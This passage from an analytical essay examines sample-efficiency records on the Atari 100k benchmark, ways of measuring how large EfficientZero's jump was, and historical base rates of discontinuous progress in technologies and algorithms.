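Schwarzer and colleagues went back to agents that don't plan. Their agent, BBF, keeps SPR's prediction task and uses a much larger network, with about 39 million parameters. Making the network bigger isn't enough by itself to raise the score. When Feigenbaum and colleagues widened BBF's network to about 210 million parameters and changed nothing else, its IQM fell from 0.84 to 0.72.

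BBF gets a benefit from its size through several techniques that other researchers had developed separately:

- **A high replay ratio.** More updates per step let BBF learn more from each piece of experience.
- **Resets.** A network that trains again and again on a small stock of early experience overfits to it and gradually loses its ability to learn from new data. BBF periodically resets part of its network to restore that ability. The stored experience survives the reset, so the network can relearn from all of it.
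- **A changing horizon.** The number of real rewards in the value target varies during training. A long horizon relies less on the agent's own estimates, while a short one gives less noisy targets.
- **A higher discount factor and weight decay.** The higher discount factor makes the agent care more about distant rewards. Weight decay keeps shrinking the network's weights, which limits overfitting.

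BBF's mean of 2.247 was higher than EfficientZero's, but its median of 0.917 was not, and it outscored the human in 12 games compared with EfficientZero's 14. The two agents are good at different games. In Chopper Command, BBF scored 7,549, slightly above the human, while EfficientZero scored 1,794. In Asterix, BBF scored 3,946 and EfficientZero 16,844. Because their overall results are so close, BBF is better evidence that agents can reach this level without search than that it improved on the record.

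### EfficientZero V2

EfficientZero V2 returned to search and reduced the computation that search needs. It tests sampled actions in rounds, dropping the weaker ones so the remaining simulations go to the best.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the correction of old data. EfficientZero shortened the stretch of recorded rewards but still used some of them, and those rewards came from an outdated policy. V2 can estimate a state's value entirely from simulation. It runs a search from that state, and each of the N simulations gives an estimate: the rewards that the model predicts along the path, plus the value network's estimate for the state at the end. The target is their average:

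V(s) = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N) / N

The agent already reruns searches on stored states to update its policy, so the new targets require no extra computation. However, errors in the model can now feed directly into the targets, whereas recorded rewards come from the real game, even if they are outdated.

Wang and colleagues cautiously claim that EfficientZero V2 surpasses or closely matches the previous best on benchmarks including Atari 100k, which suggests a modest gain there rather than another jump like EfficientZero's. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) still named V2 as the state of the art in July 2025.

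### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of the newer agents learn a model of the game and practise in it, as SimPLe did, but then play without search. One of them is Burchi and Timofte's own agent, EMERALD, whose mean of 1.34 and median of 0.51 are well below the record. They compare it only with other agents that learn a model and don't search. Its main advantage on Atari is speed. It trains on Breakout in 17 hours, while DIAMOND, which has a slightly higher mean, takes 75 on the same hardware. Burchi and Timofte designed EMERALD mainly for Crafter, a game modeled on Minecraft, and put the Atari results in an appendix.

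DyMoDreamer and EASimulus are both meant to focus the model on what moves. DyMoDreamer extends DreamerV3 with a second input that contains only the parts of the screen that have just changed. EASimulus modifies an existing agent, Simulus, to predict which parts will change next. In Peng and colleagues' tests, this raised Simulus's mean score from 1.609 to 1.818 and its median from 0.737 to 0.773.

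Zhang and colleagues call DyMoDreamer's mean of 1.566 a new state of the art, and Peng and colleagues call a mean of 1.818 a new record, but both are lower than EfficientZero's mean from 2021. Zhang and colleagues explain that they left out BBF and EfficientZero because they aimed to improve learned models, and Peng and colleagues say that they excluded agents that search. But anyone who collects records from abstracts will date the first mean above 1.5 to 2025 instead of 2021.

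The other two agents from 2026 are model-free. Chen and colleagues studied a feedback loop that inflates value estimates. When an action earns a reward, the network raises its estimate for that action both in the current state and in the next one, which looks similar. The next state's estimate is used in the target for the current state, so an increase in either estimate raises the other. Their agent limits this loop, estimates values with an ensemble of networks and resets the weights when some grow abnormally large. Its IQM of 1.070 is slightly above BBF's 1.045. Its median of 1.045 is the highest in their comparison, but they didn't include EfficientZero, which had a median of 1.160.

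MeanQ-BBF also uses an ensemble. It reached an IQM of 0.96 at a replay ratio of 2. This isn't a record either, because the main version of BBF had already reached 1.045 at a replay ratio of 8. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect MeanQ-BBF to improve at a higher replay ratio too, but they lacked the computing resources to try.

That expectation may be too optimistic. Chen and colleagues varied the replay ratio of their agent from 1 to 8 on four games. As the ratio rose, the agent kept improving on Bank Heist. It did better on Alien and Amidar at a ratio of 4 than at lower ratios, and it did best on Breakout at low ratios. Its average performance across the games rose at first and then fell. Extra computation can still improve sample efficiency, but training more often on the same data seems to help only up to a point.

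None of these 2026 results appears to beat EfficientZero V2. Peng and colleagues excluded it and other agents that use search, Chen and colleagues included neither version of EfficientZero, and Feigenbaum and colleagues tested only variants of BBF.

### A few large steps, then a slowdown

The record rose quickly until November 2021 and has moved little since. The median rose by a factor of 2.9 in 16 months, from 0.144 for SimPLe to 0.415 for SPR, and by a factor of 2.8 in the next 16 months, to 1.160 for EfficientZero. EfficientZero's median was therefore almost exactly in line with the earlier pace, although the first increase came through several papers and the second through one. The mean, by contrast, rose faster in the second period, by a factor of 2.7 compared with 1.6 in the first.

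At that pace, the median would have passed 3 by early 2023. Instead, BBF's median in 2023 was below EfficientZero's, as were those of the new agents from 2025 and 2026. Chen and colleagues' agent beats the human in 14 games, the same number as EfficientZero, and EASimulus does so in 12. The middle half of EASimulus's game scores averages about 1.07, compared with 1.05 for EfficientZero more than four years earlier. EfficientZero V2 may have raised the record somewhat, but nothing suggests that it tripled the median.

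The benchmark may account for some of the slowdown. As on the control tasks, some scores are already near the maximum. EfficientZero, for example, scored 20.6 out of 21 in Pong. In Private Eye, EfficientZero and EASimulus both scored 100, while the human scored 69,571. Games like Private Eye leave room for improvement, but a moderate gain in sample efficiency may not show up in their scores. The results are therefore stronger evidence that scores have leveled off than that sample efficiency has.

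Differences in how researchers run and report tests add more uncertainty. Burchi and Timofte list SimPLe's mean as 0.33, while Ye and colleagues give 0.443, and about three quarters of that gap comes from one game, Krull. DreamerV3's mean is 1.12 in Chen and colleagues' comparison, 1.15 in Peng and colleagues' tests and 1.25 in *NASDAQ*. Schwarzer and colleagues list EfficientZero at 25,558 points in Asterix and 809 in Alien, while EfficientZero's own paper reports 16,844 and 1,140.

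These discrepancies change the mean by roughly 0.1. EfficientZero's lead over SPR was 1.2, so changes in protocol can't explain that jump. Later gaps are much smaller, with Chen and colleagues' IQM only 0.025 higher than BBF's and EASimulus's mean within 0.09 of EfficientZero's. These published scores are too close to show which agent is better, or whether the record without search has risen at all since 2023.

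## Measuring how large a jump was

In the conference version of their paper, Ye and colleagues describe EfficientZero's mean and median scores as 170% and 180% better than those of SPR, the previous best. That means 2.7 and 2.8 times as high, but the percentages are easy to misread. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who took part in the Christiano-Yudkowsky debate, first read them as 1.7x and 1.8x and did not think the leap was huge.

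Neither ratio is a gain factor. Yudkowsky objected that a ratio of scores is a nearly meaningless measure of how far one method is ahead of another, and that the useful question is how many frames the previous best agent would need to catch up. Similarly, he said, a percentage drop in prediction error doesn't show how far GPT-3 was ahead of GPT-2. Christiano agreed that the number of frames was the natural unit.

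Nobody had the number. Yudkowsky had emailed one of EfficientZero's authors to ask for it but had not received a reply when he raised the question. The paper reports scores for the older small-budget agents only at 100,000 steps.

### Gwern Branwen's estimate

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, supplied the estimate that the debate then used. He compared EfficientZero with MuZero-Reanalyze, a version of MuZero that reruns its search on stored experience. This is also the version that Ye and colleagues call MuZero. He put its mean score at about 50% of the human level, against 190% for EfficientZero after the same amount of play. He then assumed that scores were still rising in proportion to the number of samples:

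gain factor = 190 / 50 = 3.8

So MuZero-Reanalyze would need 3.8 times as many samples to catch up, or roughly 4x.

Branwen and Yudkowsky both misstated the benchmark's budget in the debate. Branwen took it to be 200,000 frames, which put the catch-up point at 760,000, and Yudkowsky wrote of 100,000 frames. The benchmark allows 100,000 steps, which is 400,000 frames, so the catch-up point is 380,000 steps, or 1.52 million frames. The mistake doesn't change the ratio, because both agents had the same budget, but it does distort comparisons with other experiments. MuZero-Reanalyze's best-known Atari results took 200 million frames per game, which is 500 times EfficientZero's budget. A reader who took the budget to be 100,000 frames would calculate 2,000 times.

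The 50% is also rounded. Applying the same method to the scores in the paper's table gives 3.4x for the mean and 5.1x for the median.

### How the shape of the learning curve changes the answer

Branwen's assumption of proportional growth is the weakest part of the estimate. Suppose instead that the older agent's score grows as some power p of the number of samples. Then:

gain factor = (new score / old score)^(1/p)

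Proportional growth is the case p = 1. If the score grows with the square root of samples, p is 1/2, and the older agent needs four times the samples to double its score. Branwen's 3.8x then becomes 3.8², or about 14x. The same calculation for other comparisons gives:

| Older agent and measure | Score ratio | Gain factor, proportional growth | Gain factor, square-root growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, Branwen's figures | 3.8 | 3.8x | 14x |
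| MuZero, mean | 3.4 | 3.4x | 11x |
| MuZero, median | 5.1 | 5.1x | 26x |
| SPR, mean | 2.7 | 2.7x | 7.3x |
| SPR, median | 2.8 | 2.8x | 7.8x |

In real learning curves, p varies from game to game. OTRainbow, the retuned Rainbow agent, has published scores at both 100,000 and 500,000 steps. Solving for p between them gives about 1.1 in Kangaroo, 0.4 in Pong and almost 0 in Alien. If SPR's mean score grew with p = 0.4, SPR would need about 12 times as many samples to match EfficientZero.

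Where p is close to 0, the older agent has reached a plateau and may never catch up, so the gain factor has no finite value. Shah warned in the debate that Atari agents often level off like this. Freeway looks like an example, except that the newer agent is the one behind. SPR scored 24.4 there. MuZero scored 21.8, as did all three EfficientZero runs that Ye and colleagues list in their revised paper and every version of EfficientZero with a component removed. Identical scores from such different agents suggest that they all got stuck on the same simple strategy, in which case more samples might not help EfficientZero catch up with SPR.

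After 200 million frames, MuZero-Reanalyze had a mean score far above EfficientZero's, so it must have reached EfficientZero's level with less than 500 times the data. The comparison is rough because the long runs used a larger network and a wider set of games. There is no similar upper limit for SPR, which was designed for small amounts of data.

A forecaster who has only the scores at 100,000 steps should therefore report a range. Roughly 3x to 8x against SPR seems reasonable, with a real chance that the true figure is higher.

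### Converting the gain into months of progress

At Dorner's Atari doubling times of 10 to 18 months, Branwen's 4x equals 20 to 36 months of progress. The lead over the trend is that figure minus the time between the older agent's release and EfficientZero's, which is 16 months for SPR and about 24 months for MuZero.

| Gain factor | Older agent | Months of progress | Months since older agent | Months ahead of trend |
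|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x, Branwen's estimate | MuZero | 20 to 36 | 24 | −4 to 12 |
| 2.7x, proportional growth | SPR | 14 to 26 | 16 | −2 to 10 |
| 7.3x, square-root growth | SPR | 29 to 52 | 16 | 13 to 36 |

If scores grow in proportion to samples, EfficientZero was between zero and ten months ahead of trend, which is hardly a jump. If they grow with the square root of samples, it was one to three years ahead. The estimate depends most on the shape of SPR's learning curve beyond 100,000 steps, which is easy to measure compared with inventing a new agent. Dorner's doubling times add further uncertainty because they come from agents with much larger budgets.

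Comparing EfficientZero with DQN also gives a rough check that doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. Ye and colleagues say EfficientZero performs about as well as DQN did with 500 times the data. "About as well" is fair, because DQN had a higher mean on the 26 games (2.20 to 1.904) but a lower median (0.959 to 1.160). The 500x gain covers all the progress in the 81 months between the two agents, not just the jump. It amounts to about nine doublings, or one every nine months. Dorner's doubling time at DQN's score was 11 months. At that rate nine doublings take 99 months, so EfficientZero was about 18 months ahead of the long-run trend. This estimate is probably too high, because Atari 100k leaves out many of the games on which learning is slowest, and DQN may have come close to its final score well before 200 million frames.

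### Comparing the jump with the years before it

Christiano instead compared gains from year to year. He guessed that MuZero was a 2x improvement over the best agent of the year before, and that the earlier agent was perhaps a 4x improvement over the best of the year before that. With Branwen's figure for EfficientZero, the yearly gains are 4x, 2x and 4x, so EfficientZero's gain doesn't stand out. But Christiano suspected that its true gain was more than 4x.

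The baseline for such a comparison has to leave out the jump. The gains from the first two years multiply to 8x, which is three doublings in 24 months, or one every eight months. At that rate, the third year's 4x gain equals 16 months of progress in 12 months. If the forecaster includes the third year in the baseline, the total is 32x in 36 months, the doubling time falls to 7.2 months, and the same gain equals only about 14 months of progress.

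Including a jump in the baseline makes the jump look smaller, because it steepens the trend it is measured against. This error grows with the size of the jump. If EfficientZero's gain were really 14x, it would equal 30 months of progress at the rate of the first two years, but only 20 months at a rate that includes the jump.

However, leaving out the jump reduces the baseline to two numbers, which is too few to show much about what is normal. We can treat each year's number of doublings, here 2 and 1, as an independent draw from a bell curve with unknown center and width. The standard formula for predicting one more draw then gives a one-in-three chance of a gain of 4x or more and about a one-in-nine chance of 14x or more. Its 95% range runs from a large fall in sample efficiency to a gain of over 5,000x.

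Sample efficiency can't really fall at the frontier, because the old agent remains available, so the formula's range extends too low. But the upper end of the range is worth taking seriously. Christiano's sequence is almost as consistent with 4x gains being rare as with their being routine. It supports his claim that a 4x year wasn't shocking, but it can't show that EfficientZero was typical.

### Choosing the right predecessor

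Branwen's estimate compares EfficientZero with MuZero, which wasn't the previous best. Christiano pointed out during the debate that SPR, from a much smaller academic group, held the record in late 2020, and that MuZero had never set one on this task. The version of MuZero that Ye and colleagues tested also had a much smaller network than the original.

Comparing EfficientZero with MuZero shows what EfficientZero's additions achieved, but a forecaster should compare it with SPR to measure how far the frontier moved. Assuming proportional growth, using SPR instead of MuZero as the baseline lowers the gain from 3.4x to 2.7x by mean score and from 5.1x to 2.8x by median.

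Christiano noted that if another agent was better than MuZero, progress from 2019 to 2020 must have been more than 2x, and progress from 2020 to 2021 less than 4x. Measuring from the wrong predecessor therefore overstates the jump and understates the earlier trend, and both errors make the jump seem more unusual than it was.

### Allowing for noise

The conference version of the EfficientZero paper doesn't give scores for individual runs. The revised version lists three runs per game, and in Asterix they scored 15,031, 18,422 and 43,220. EfficientZero's mean over the whole benchmark would be 0.13 higher if all three Asterix runs had matched the best one than if all three had matched the worst. In a table of smaller experiments in the same paper, the full agent scores only 6,219 in Asterix.

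The three-run averages also changed the headline claim. The mean rose from 1.904 to 1.943 and the median fell from 1.160 to 1.090, so the claimed improvement went from 170% to 176% on the mean and from 180% to 163% on the median. Against SPR's median, the gain factor falls from 2.8x to 2.6x under proportional growth and from 7.8x to 6.9x under square-root growth.

Agarwal and colleagues tested how many runs researchers need to reliably detect an improvement of a given size. They trained SPR 100 times on every game and compared its scores with a second set of SPR scores that they had raised by a fixed percentage. When they compared median scores, detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. When they didn't raise the scores, the medians of two sets of 100 runs could still differ by as much as 20%.

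"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting an interval instead of a single score. To compute it, a researcher draws runs at random from those available for each game, allowing repeats, and calculates the overall score from that sample. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. With five runs each, SPR's lead over DrQ in median score had an interval from −0.09 to 0.18. SPR probably was better, since the SPR paper reports higher scores than DrQ on 23 of the 26 games, but five runs leave the size of the improvement almost unknown, and a trend fitted to such small improvements is just as uncertain.

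Ye and colleagues calculated such intervals in their revised version, and EfficientZero was clearly ahead of every earlier agent. EfficientZero had only three runs, while most of the rival agents had ten. Its interval is probably too narrow, because Agarwal and colleagues found that the method understates uncertainty with only three runs. The exact size of EfficientZero's lead is therefore uncertain, but noise that can hide an improvement of 25% is very unlikely to produce one of 160% or more.

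More runs would settle how large the jump was, but one run of EfficientZero on one game takes seven hours on four graphics processors (GPUs). A hundred runs on each of the 26 games would take a single GPU more than eight years.

The way researchers choose the runs they report can also create a false jump. The reported score for an agent called SUNRISE used the best of eight settings for each game, with three runs per setting. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same procedure to DER, the agent SUNRISE was built on, but varied a dummy setting that had no effect. This raised DER's score enough to account for much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement.

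### Counting the games that improved

Because Breakout and Demon Attack account for so much of EfficientZero's mean, it also helps to count the games that improved faster than before. Christiano did this using the paper's table. For each game he took three scores: SimPLe's, the better of MuZero's and SPR's, and EfficientZero's. He treated them as equally spaced in time, which is roughly accurate because SimPLe, SPR and EfficientZero appeared at 16-month intervals. He then looked for games where the last step was a significant improvement (more than 30%) and more than 50% larger than the step before.

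He counted about eight games out of 27, though the benchmark has 26. His list has nine: Asterix, Breakout, Gopher, Kung Fu Master, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest, with Chopper Command and Crazy Climber as near misses. If "30%" means 30 percentage points of the human score, the count is ten. Assault, Demon Attack and Krull are added, while Seaquest and Chopper Command are removed because EfficientZero remains far below the human score in both.

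By either count, progress sped up on well under half of the benchmark. Christiano didn't regard this as evidence against big progress, and that seems right, because a method that helps a great deal on a third of the games is a large advance on those games. Using one gain factor for all 26 games is a problem, though, because SPR was still ahead in seven of them, where the gain factor is below 1, while in Breakout the older agents might have needed many times more data to reach EfficientZero's score. If learning curves are available, it is better to calculate a gain factor for each game and report the median and the spread.

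### Separating new ideas from computation and combination

EfficientZero used 28 GPU-hours per game. The small-budget agents that Agarwal and colleagues trained, including SPR, took three to five hours on one GPU. EfficientZero used roughly six to nine times as much computation, though the GPUs may not have been comparable. Much of this computation went into search, because EfficientZero ran 50 simulations for each move and further searches on nearly all of the stored data.

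The gain in sample efficiency is still real, but part of it may have been available earlier to anyone who used more computation. SR-SPR, a later variant of SPR, makes more updates per step and regularly resets part of its network. In Schwarzer and colleagues' comparison, SPR outscores the human in six games, SR-SPR in nine and EfficientZero in 14. So more training without search closes some of the gap between SPR and EfficientZero, although the resets were a new idea too. A fair test of EfficientZero's ideas would give the older agent the same amount of computation.

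A jump can also come from combining existing methods. Christiano argued that "simply stapling together the prior methods" would have beaten the previous best significantly, even if neither method made the other work better. This can be tested with the paper's table, in which MuZero beat SPR in nine of the 26 games. An agent that matched the better of the two in every game would have a mean score of 0.91 and a median of 0.48, compared with 0.70 and 0.415 for SPR alone.

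That improves the mean by 29% and the median by 16%, though both figures are slightly inflated because choosing the higher of two noisy scores favors lucky runs. Christiano was right that the record could be beaten without new ideas. But EfficientZero's mean is still 2.1 times the imaginary agent's, and its median 2.4 times. Most of the jump came from the parts working together, or from the other additions.

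Ye and colleagues' tests can't distinguish between these two explanations, because each test removed only one addition. A version with only the consistency loss would have been closest to simply combining SPR's training with MuZero's search. Christiano guessed that an academic in the field would have expected that combination to give a significant gain but use more computation. If that guess is right, a forecaster who had asked researchers in 2020 could have predicted part of the jump.

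### A checklist for a claimed jump

1. Convert every budget to the same unit, and state the score at which the gain factor applies.
2. Find the best earlier result of any kind, including agents that the new paper leaves out, and note its date.
3. Look for the older agent's learning curve beyond the test budget. If there isn't one, calculate the gain under both proportional and square-root growth, and consider whether the older agent had leveled off.
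4. Fit the earlier trend without the new result, then subtract the time since the last record.
5. Check the number of training runs, the width of the intervals, and whether the scores are final scores or the best of several.
6. Recalculate the gain without the two or three highest-scoring games, and count the games in which the older agent still wins.
7. Compare the computation per run.
8. Estimate what a simple combination of the existing methods would have scored.

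## How often large jumps occur in other technologies and algorithms

Atari 100k has had too few records to show how unusual a jump like EfficientZero's is, so a forecaster needs a base rate, the share of comparable cases in which a jump occurred. Several researchers have estimated this rate for technology in general or for algorithms, but their results depend heavily on how they chose their cases.

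### AI Impacts' search for jumps

The largest collection is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. It covers 38 trends in 21 case studies, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

For each new data point, the researchers calculated how many years of progress it represented at the earlier rate, then subtracted the years since the last data point. In their example, a measure that has been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress in five years, which puts it 95 years ahead of trend. Catching up after a lull therefore doesn't count as a jump, as AI Impacts (2019) points out.

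The researchers recorded every jump of at least ten years. They called a jump robust if they judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

| Type of jump | Number of jumps | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| At least 10 years, robust | 20 | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| At least 100 years, robust | 14 | 12 of 38 (32%) |

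Some events caused jumps in several trends at once, so only ten events account for the 14 jumps in the last row.

These percentages overstate how often jumps occur in an arbitrary technology, because the researchers looked for technologies that had jumped. They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound. The bound isn't strict, because the researchers examined only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps in the rest.

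The results also depend on the assumed shape of the trend. British warship size accounts for 19 of the 88 jumps if the trend is assumed to be linear or exponential. But a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply toward a fixed date, fits the data better, and none of the 19 count as jumps relative to that curve.

### What the ten largest cases had in common

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. The table gives each new record's lead over the trend and its ratio to the previous data point.

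| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend | Ratio to previous point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 | 4.8 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 | 5 to 6 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,100 | 32 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,300 | 78 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 230 | 2.5 |
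| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and military payloads | 350 | 4.1 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | 130 | 1.9 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | 6,800 | 2,400 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of military payloads | 500 | 35 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 | 2.7 |

Some of these jumps happened because a fast-improving technology crossed a threshold. Early planes were about as fast as ocean liners but couldn't cross an ocean, so their increasing speed had no effect on the transatlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919 at about four times the speed of the best liners. Grace argues that an observer could have predicted the missile jump in the same way, because a ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots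 to cross the Atlantic.

A similar jump may occur when researchers first apply a method to a benchmark. The kind of search MuZero uses had been improving for years on problems with plentiful data before Ye and colleagues adapted it to learn from two hours of play. Forecasters can look for methods that are improving quickly elsewhere and ask what keeps them from performing competitively on the benchmark.

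Nuclear weapons relied on newly discovered physics and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The cause of the jump is less obvious for the Paris Gun, which Germany built to frighten Parisians and which was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but that nobody had thought it worth building.

AI Impacts also sorted the trends by how closely each measure matched what people were trying to achieve. Sixteen trends measured a product feature, such as ship size, that is desirable but isn't the main purpose of most of the work. Eleven of these had a jump of at least 100 years. Six trends measured something close to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and none of these had a jump that large.

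Sample efficiency was a feature for most researchers who trained agents on 200 million frames, but it is the goal for those who work on Atari 100k. This suggests that large jumps were more likely before Atari 100k existed than they are now. The comparison between features and goals is rough, however, because several of the 16 feature trends measure the same buildings or ships in slightly different ways.

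### Why calendar years are a poor unit for fast trends

EfficientZero was at most about three years ahead of trend, so it would fall below this study's ten-year threshold, as would most advances in AI. The study finds no ten-year jump in computer chess between 1984 and 2018, and none in image recognition when AlexNet appeared. Its data therefore can't show how common jumps of EfficientZero's size are.

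A threshold measured in years of progress is very hard to meet in a field with a short doubling time. If sample efficiency doubles every 12 months, a result ten years ahead of trend must use about 1,000 times fewer samples than expected. On Atari 100k, that would mean learning a game in about 100 steps, or less than seven seconds of play. A result 100 years ahead would need about 10³⁰ times fewer samples, which is impossible.

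When a trend is slow, on the other hand, even a modest jump can count as many years of progress. The George Washington Bridge was less than twice as long as the previous record holder, but it counts as 130 years ahead because bridge spans had lengthened so slowly. The median ratio for the ten events is about 5, and EfficientZero improved on SPR by a factor of roughly 3 to 8. Its proportional gain was therefore typical of the ten, although a ratio of heights or temperatures isn't strictly comparable with a ratio of samples. The gain amounts to far fewer years because sample efficiency was already improving quickly.

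On average, 1.4% of new data points produced a robust jump of at least 100 years of progress. In trends with at least one such jump, the rate was 4.9%, and these jumps accounted for 38% of all progress. The average rate per year was only 0.1%, but that average includes long stretches of ancient and medieval history, so rates per data point carry over better to a fast-moving field. By comparison, EfficientZero accounted for about half the rise in the median Atari 100k score between 2019 and 2021, measured on a logarithmic scale.

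### Effort and delay in the AI Impacts data

The researchers also recorded the time between each jump and the previous data point. Grouping the 88 jumps by this delay gives:

| Years since previous data point | Jumps | At least 100 years ahead | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 25 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 to 5 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| 6 to 20 | 27 | 8 | 4 |
| More than 20 | 18 | 15 | 3 |

Jumps after more than 20 years were usually very large, but this is weak evidence that long waits lead to bigger jumps, because 11 of these 18 cases are pyramids or estimates of book production that are 50 or 100 years apart. Where data are sparse and progress is slow, a modest advance can easily equal centuries of progress at the earlier rate. All three robust jumps in the last row are the Pyramid of Djoser, which the researchers counted under three definitions of height.

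Among the ten largest robust events, the median delay was 3.5 years, and only the pyramid had a delay of more than 12 years. The delay for the second telegraph cable was eight years, mostly because the project lacked support after the first cable failed.

These figures can't show whether a long wait makes a jump more likely, because the list contains only jumps. A proper test would also need the delays before ordinary records. If ordinary records in these trends also arrived about every four years, a median delay of 3.5 years before jumps would not be evidence that long waits make them more likely.

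The data on effort are much thinner. The researchers guessed the effort directed at a measure, from 1 (least) to 5 (most), for only 15 of the 88 jumps, all of them in transatlantic travel and communication:

| Event | Years ahead of trend | Messages | Military payloads | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus's second voyage, 1493 | 1,465 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| First telegraph, 1858 | 2,100 | 4 | – | – |
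| Second telegraph, 1866 | 1,300 | 4 | – | – |
| Steamship Oregon, 1884 | 10 | – | 1 | 4 |
| Non-stop flight, 1919 | 350 | – | 3 | 3 |
| Focke-Wulf Condor, 1938 | 19 | – | 2 | 3 |
| Lockheed Constellation, 1945 | 25 | – | 2 | 3 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | 500 | – | 3 | – |
| Concorde, 1970s | 19 | – | – | 4 |

The average effort rating is 2.75 for jumps of at least 100 years and 2.7 for smaller ones, so jump size shows no relation to effort. This is very weak evidence against the idea that neglected measures have larger jumps, because the ratings are guesses by people who knew how each case turned out, and the nine events aren't independent. As with delay, ordinary records have no ratings. It also matters when effort is rated, because decades of low effort followed by a sudden push could produce a large jump, and a single rating doesn't separate that from steady effort.

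### Sempere's less selective sample

To avoid AI Impacts' selection problem, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. After reading briefly about each one, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, including those in aviation, nuclear weapons and aluminium. That gives a base rate of 24% of the 50 technologies.

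For all of the 12 technologies except printing, Sempere measured the wait from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The average wait was 88 years, which implies roughly a 1% chance of a big jump per year. This is about five times AI Impacts' yearly rate for trends with at least one robust jump of 100 years or more. Much of the difference comes from measuring from the Industrial Revolution. His rate is also based only on technologies that had a big jump, so it doesn't apply to a field where none has occurred.

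Sempere had no numerical threshold for "big" and often no data series to check. He counted the MOSFET, the type of transistor used in integrated circuits, as a possible big jump. However, William Nordhaus's data on the cost of computing show almost no change in pace around the MOSFET's invention in 1959. Sempere suspected that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many.

To compare his count with AI Impacts' results, he assumed that a third of his 12 would meet its standard for a large, robust jump. That leaves four of 50, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%. He thought the robustness requirement was too strict because it probably excludes real jumps for which data are missing or ambiguous.

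A member of the AI Impacts team found this estimate reasonable but suspected that the one-third assumption was inaccurate. The team had already investigated eight of the areas on Sempere's list, seven of which he had called plausibly big. It had found large, robust jumps in three of those seven (43%). The team member also warned that some of Sempere's categories are very broad. Robotics, for example, contains many separate technologies, so it could include a jump somewhere even if jumps in any one technology are rare.

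Sempere replied that eight cases were too few to distinguish a third from 43%. He also compared broad and narrow categories and found big jumps in 24% of each, so breadth doesn't seem to explain his result, although he had only about 20 broad categories to compare.

The main problem for forecasters is that Sempere's rate covers the whole history of a technology. They can't convert a 10% chance of a large jump at some point in the history of aviation into a chance that the next Atari record will be a jump.

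### Jumps in algorithms

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) reports that algorithms tended to improve incrementally and relatively smoothly on a scale of years. The domains were logic solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring, mixed integer programming (a type of optimization), and some forms of machine learning, according to MIRI's announcement of the report, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware.

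This sample also has a selection problem. AI Impacts notes that mixed integer programming attracted attention because its performance had improved, while progress on other optimization problems was less consistent. The machine learning data end in 2013, before most of the field's recent progress. A curve that looks smooth on a scale of years could still contain a jump of one or two years.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) used a much larger sample, 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks, and reached a different conclusion. A family is all the algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. Families averaged only 1.44 improvements after the first algorithm. About half improved little or not at all, while 14% had transformative gains.

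They describe this pattern as "large, but infrequent improvements". One example is the maximum subarray problem, which asks for the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. For a list of length n, the first method, from 1977, took on the order of n³ operations. Within two years, researchers had found methods that took n² and then n log n, and in 1982 they found one that took n. For a list of a million numbers, the step from n³ to n² alone cuts the number of operations by a factor of about a million.

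Part of this unevenness arises because Sherry and Thompson counted an improvement only if it changed how the worst-case number of operations grows with the size of the problem. An algorithm that was three times as fast on every list would not count. Leaving out the small gains leaves only large steps separated by gaps. They checked whether constant factors changed their overall estimates, and in most families the effect was negligible. But that check compared only the first and last algorithms in each family, so it can't show how smooth progress was in between.

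The survey also covers only exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct answer, so it excludes methods that learn approximate solutions, as every Atari agent does.

### How uneven progress in language models has been

Research on language models is closer to reinforcement learning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, halving every eight months. This overall rate doesn't show whether progress came from many small improvements or a few large ones.

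In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes reduced the computation by less than a factor of 2. A modern model with all the tested improvements was 7.9 times as efficient as the older baseline design, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains. The improvements partly overlapped, unlike the additions in EfficientZero, which reinforced each other.

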